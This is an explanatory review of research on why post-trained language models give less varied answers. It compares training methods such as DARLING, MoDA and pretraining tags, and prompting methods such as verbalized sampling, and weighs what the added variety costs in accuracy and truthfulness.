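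After measuring how much variety GRPO removed, Li and colleagues developed DARLING, which multiplies a score for quality by a score for difference. Compared with GRPO on four sets of competition math problems, DARLING raised accuracy on a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right rose more, by 7.6 and 10.2 points respectively. Variety made the models better at math here, presumably because they tried more methods during training.

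*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to play six roles. Each role is defined only by a numbered instruction, such as "You are role 1", and all six answer the same request. A reward model scores the answers, and those that score above a threshold earn a bonus for their distance from the most similar of the other five. The threshold depends on how well the original model answered the same request. Penalties for length, odd formatting and switching languages discourage some easy ways of making answers differ.

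The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning. Variety is the average embedding distance between answers to the same request, and accuracy is the average over seven tests of skill.

| Model | Variety, Infinity-Chat | Variety, four test sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, chat prompts | 0.185 | 0.229 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 0.203 | 0.312 | 57.9% |
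| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.419 | 73.2% |

MoDA appears to do well on both variety and accuracy, but the two results come from different uses of the model. Variety was measured on answers written in the six roles, and accuracy on single answers written without a role. The accuracy results show that MoDA training didn't damage the model's ordinary answers, but not that the more varied answers were as good.

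The six roles in the prompts also account for roughly 30% to 40% of MoDA's gain in variety. MoDA's answers were 77% more varied than the original model's when the original model was only told to play those roles, and the exact share depends on which test sets that comparison covers.

With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the average distance between MoDA's answers on Infinity-Chat reached 0.909. Randomly chosen answers in Qiu and colleagues' study, most of which responded to different requests, were about as far apart, though the two studies used different embedding models. On another test set, variety rose from 0.258 to 0.800 while the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Some of this variety may come from answers that drifted away from the request.

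A small example in the paper shows this. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Few lists of great books include *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, and the model seems to have developed a new habit of choosing titles containing "night".

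A method that rewards difference could increase variety whatever had reduced it, so its success is weak evidence about the original cause. For example, a model might keep writing about rivers because of a quirk in the reward model, narrow example answers or the training text. A bonus for writing about weavers instead would help in all three cases.

### Keeping the variety of the original training text

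Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, blame the example answers in SFT. Their study, published in May, separates what an answer is about, *z*, from how the model writes it, *y*. If *x* is the request, the probability of an answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

SFT should improve *Q*, the quality of the writing. But it also changes *R*, the range of subjects, to match a much smaller collection of examples.

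To protect *R*, Springer and colleagues have a language model label passages in the original training text with short tags for features such as topic, place and characters. The new model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. SFT uses tagged examples too, but almost never adjusts the model's predictions of the tags. When a user asks for a story, the finished model first writes tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" and then a story to match.

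The models had up to 2.5 billion parameters, and a judge labeled their stories for eight features, including setting, genre and the main character's name. For the largest model, the average entropy of these labels was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags prevented about 85% of the drop in entropy. Average accuracy on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests was practically the same with the tags as after ordinary SFT (62.3% and 62.4%).

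The tags have to be included from the start of training. Adding them only during SFT gave little more variety than ordinary SFT, so developers can't apply the method to an existing base model. The stories could also be clumsy. One published example begins with a soaring crime rate and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

No evaluator scored the models' answers in any of this training, so a model can lose much of its variety without one. In a further test, Springer and colleagues restricted the SFT stories to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the ordinary model's stories covered a correspondingly narrower or wider range of topics. Evaluators had probably shaped the models that wrote many of the examples in the main experiment, as with Olmo 3. But the topic test shows that a narrow set of examples is enough to narrow a model, regardless of why the examples are narrow.

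### Asking for several answers

The simplest remedy changes only the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five responses to each request, each with a numerical probability. They tell it to sample at random from the full range of responses, or only from unusual ones with probabilities below 0.10.

They argue that a model trained on ratings from people with a typicality bias will give the most typical answer to any request. A request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is a realistic spread of jokes, like the one in the original training text. For example, models asked to name a US state kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities instead, the probabilities were close to how often each state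 appears in a large collection of web text.

In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, and Zhang and colleagues report that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Larger models benefited more. Factual accuracy and safety held up in their tests, but quality declined when they asked for too many responses at once.

The method's success doesn't show that typicality bias caused the problem, because a model whose SFT examples had taught it a single coffee joke would also have to produce others when asked for five. The method gives more choice to someone who reads all five jokes, but if a thousand people each get the same five, only five jokes circulate among them. An app could make the answers vary between users too by asking for five responses and showing each user one at random.

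Schaeffer and colleagues tested even simpler changes on their 12 metaphor topics and 15 models. One prompt told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to consider what most language models would write and do something else. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread out. The poet prompt raised effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within a typical model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all 15.

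The gain in the variety of ideas was less clear. A language model labeled the main idea of each metaphor. Among the metaphors it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. But the share of metaphors it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

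### Can a prompt restore what training removed?

The hivemind paper concluded that developers need to fix sameness in training. Its evidence was that answers stayed similar under min-p, a method of choosing tokens that is supposed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is weak evidence about the others. They also cite an earlier reanalysis of ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found no increase in variety over ordinary sampling.

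Karouzos and colleagues make a similar claim from their work on Olmo 3, that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" (when the model is used, after training). Their test was narrower than this claim. They made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which barely changed the variety of the answers but lowered accuracy by up to 32 percentage points on the hardest tasks. This is good evidence that reasoning aloud didn't make the answers similar. But they didn't ask the models for variety, so the result doesn't conflict with those of Zhang or Schaeffer.

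| Study | Change to how the model answers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | No reasoning before the answer | Embedding distance among 16 answers | Almost no change |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Five new wordings of the request | Spread of embeddings, number of ideas | Much more spread, no clear gain in ideas |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five responses with probabilities | Variety in creative writing | Recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety |
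| Springer and colleagues | Brainstorming first, or several stories at once | Variety of story features | Partial recovery |

Springer and colleagues come closest to testing both sides' claims, because they compared base models with finished Qwen and Llama models of several sizes under different prompts. Asking for several stories at once evidently recovered much of the finished models' lost variety, but they were still much less varied than the base models. Larger base models were more varied than smaller ones, while larger finished models were generally less varied.

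Jang and colleagues help explain why. They asked GPT-4o for random draws from a stated distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. Eight prompts asked for one draw at a time, and all failed, even one that told the model about its bias and one that gave it a procedure to follow. The average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. Two other prompts, which asked for many draws at once or for the probabilities themselves, reduced that distance to 0.03. This improvement is partly trivial, because the model only had to repeat numbers from the prompt. The paper's survey experiment is better evidence that models describe a distribution more accurately than they draw from it, because the model had to estimate public opinion itself.

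Forbidding a favorite answer didn't help much either. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its replies. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of its replies.

Jang and colleagues also showed that training produces this tendency. They took the difference between the parameters of a base model and those of its finished version, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The more they added, the worse the model became at random draws. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the target rose from 0.198 for the base model to 0.459 with the full difference added, and to 0.519 with 125% of it.

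So training seems to determine the answer a model gives when someone asks once in the ordinary way, though asking differently can still produce many of the alternatives. Most people ask in the ordinary way, so the default answer is the one that spreads. A company could change that by rewriting their requests automatically, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. These prompting experiments can't identify which stage of training set the default, because a prompt can get around the default regardless of how the model learned it.

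### What variety costs

The most direct drawback is that some users get a weaker answer than they otherwise would. For MARA, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an upper bound on this loss. If the scores are accurate and the threshold is 0.2 below the best answer's score, raters would prefer the best answer to any other answer above the threshold at most 55% of the time. If the threshold is 2 below, that limit rises to 88%. A developer can choose how much quality to give up by setting the threshold, but this control is only as reliable as the reward model's scores.

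Variety can also be worthless. A version of MoDA trained with only the reward for difference gave the most varied answers of all the versions tested, but its accuracy collapsed when it played the six roles. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which counts how many distinct correct solutions a model can find, warns that an unusual solution "may be risky or costly even when it passes the validator". Most people would rather run a program that edits files in place than one that deletes the folder and rebuilds it, even if both produce the same files.

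The danger is greatest on factual questions. Suppose that when asked whether people landed on the Moon in 1969, a model answers yes 99% of the time and no 1% of the time. If the reward model scores a fluent denial above the threshold, then under MARA's ideal solution the model gives both answers equally often. Inverse probability scaling has the same result if both answers get equal rewards. Ordinary training would have left the denial at 1% or less as long as it didn't score higher than the truth. Reward models do make such mistakes. One example is the Skywork model that gave higher scores to answers with invented details about events that never happened.

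Developers can avoid this by asking for variety only where it is useful. MoDA returns to its ordinary behavior when the prompt names no role, and its researchers recommend leaving the role out for questions such as Einstein's date of birth. Many requests are harder to sort because they mix facts with choices. Two plans for a weekend in Rome can reasonably include different museums, but they should give the same opening time for any museum that appears in both.

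A model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong, though. Karouzos and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For every model, the most frequent of 16 answers was right less often than a single answer generated without randomness. They suggest that the models had settled on the misconceptions. If so, asking again would only have made a user more confident in a wrong answer.
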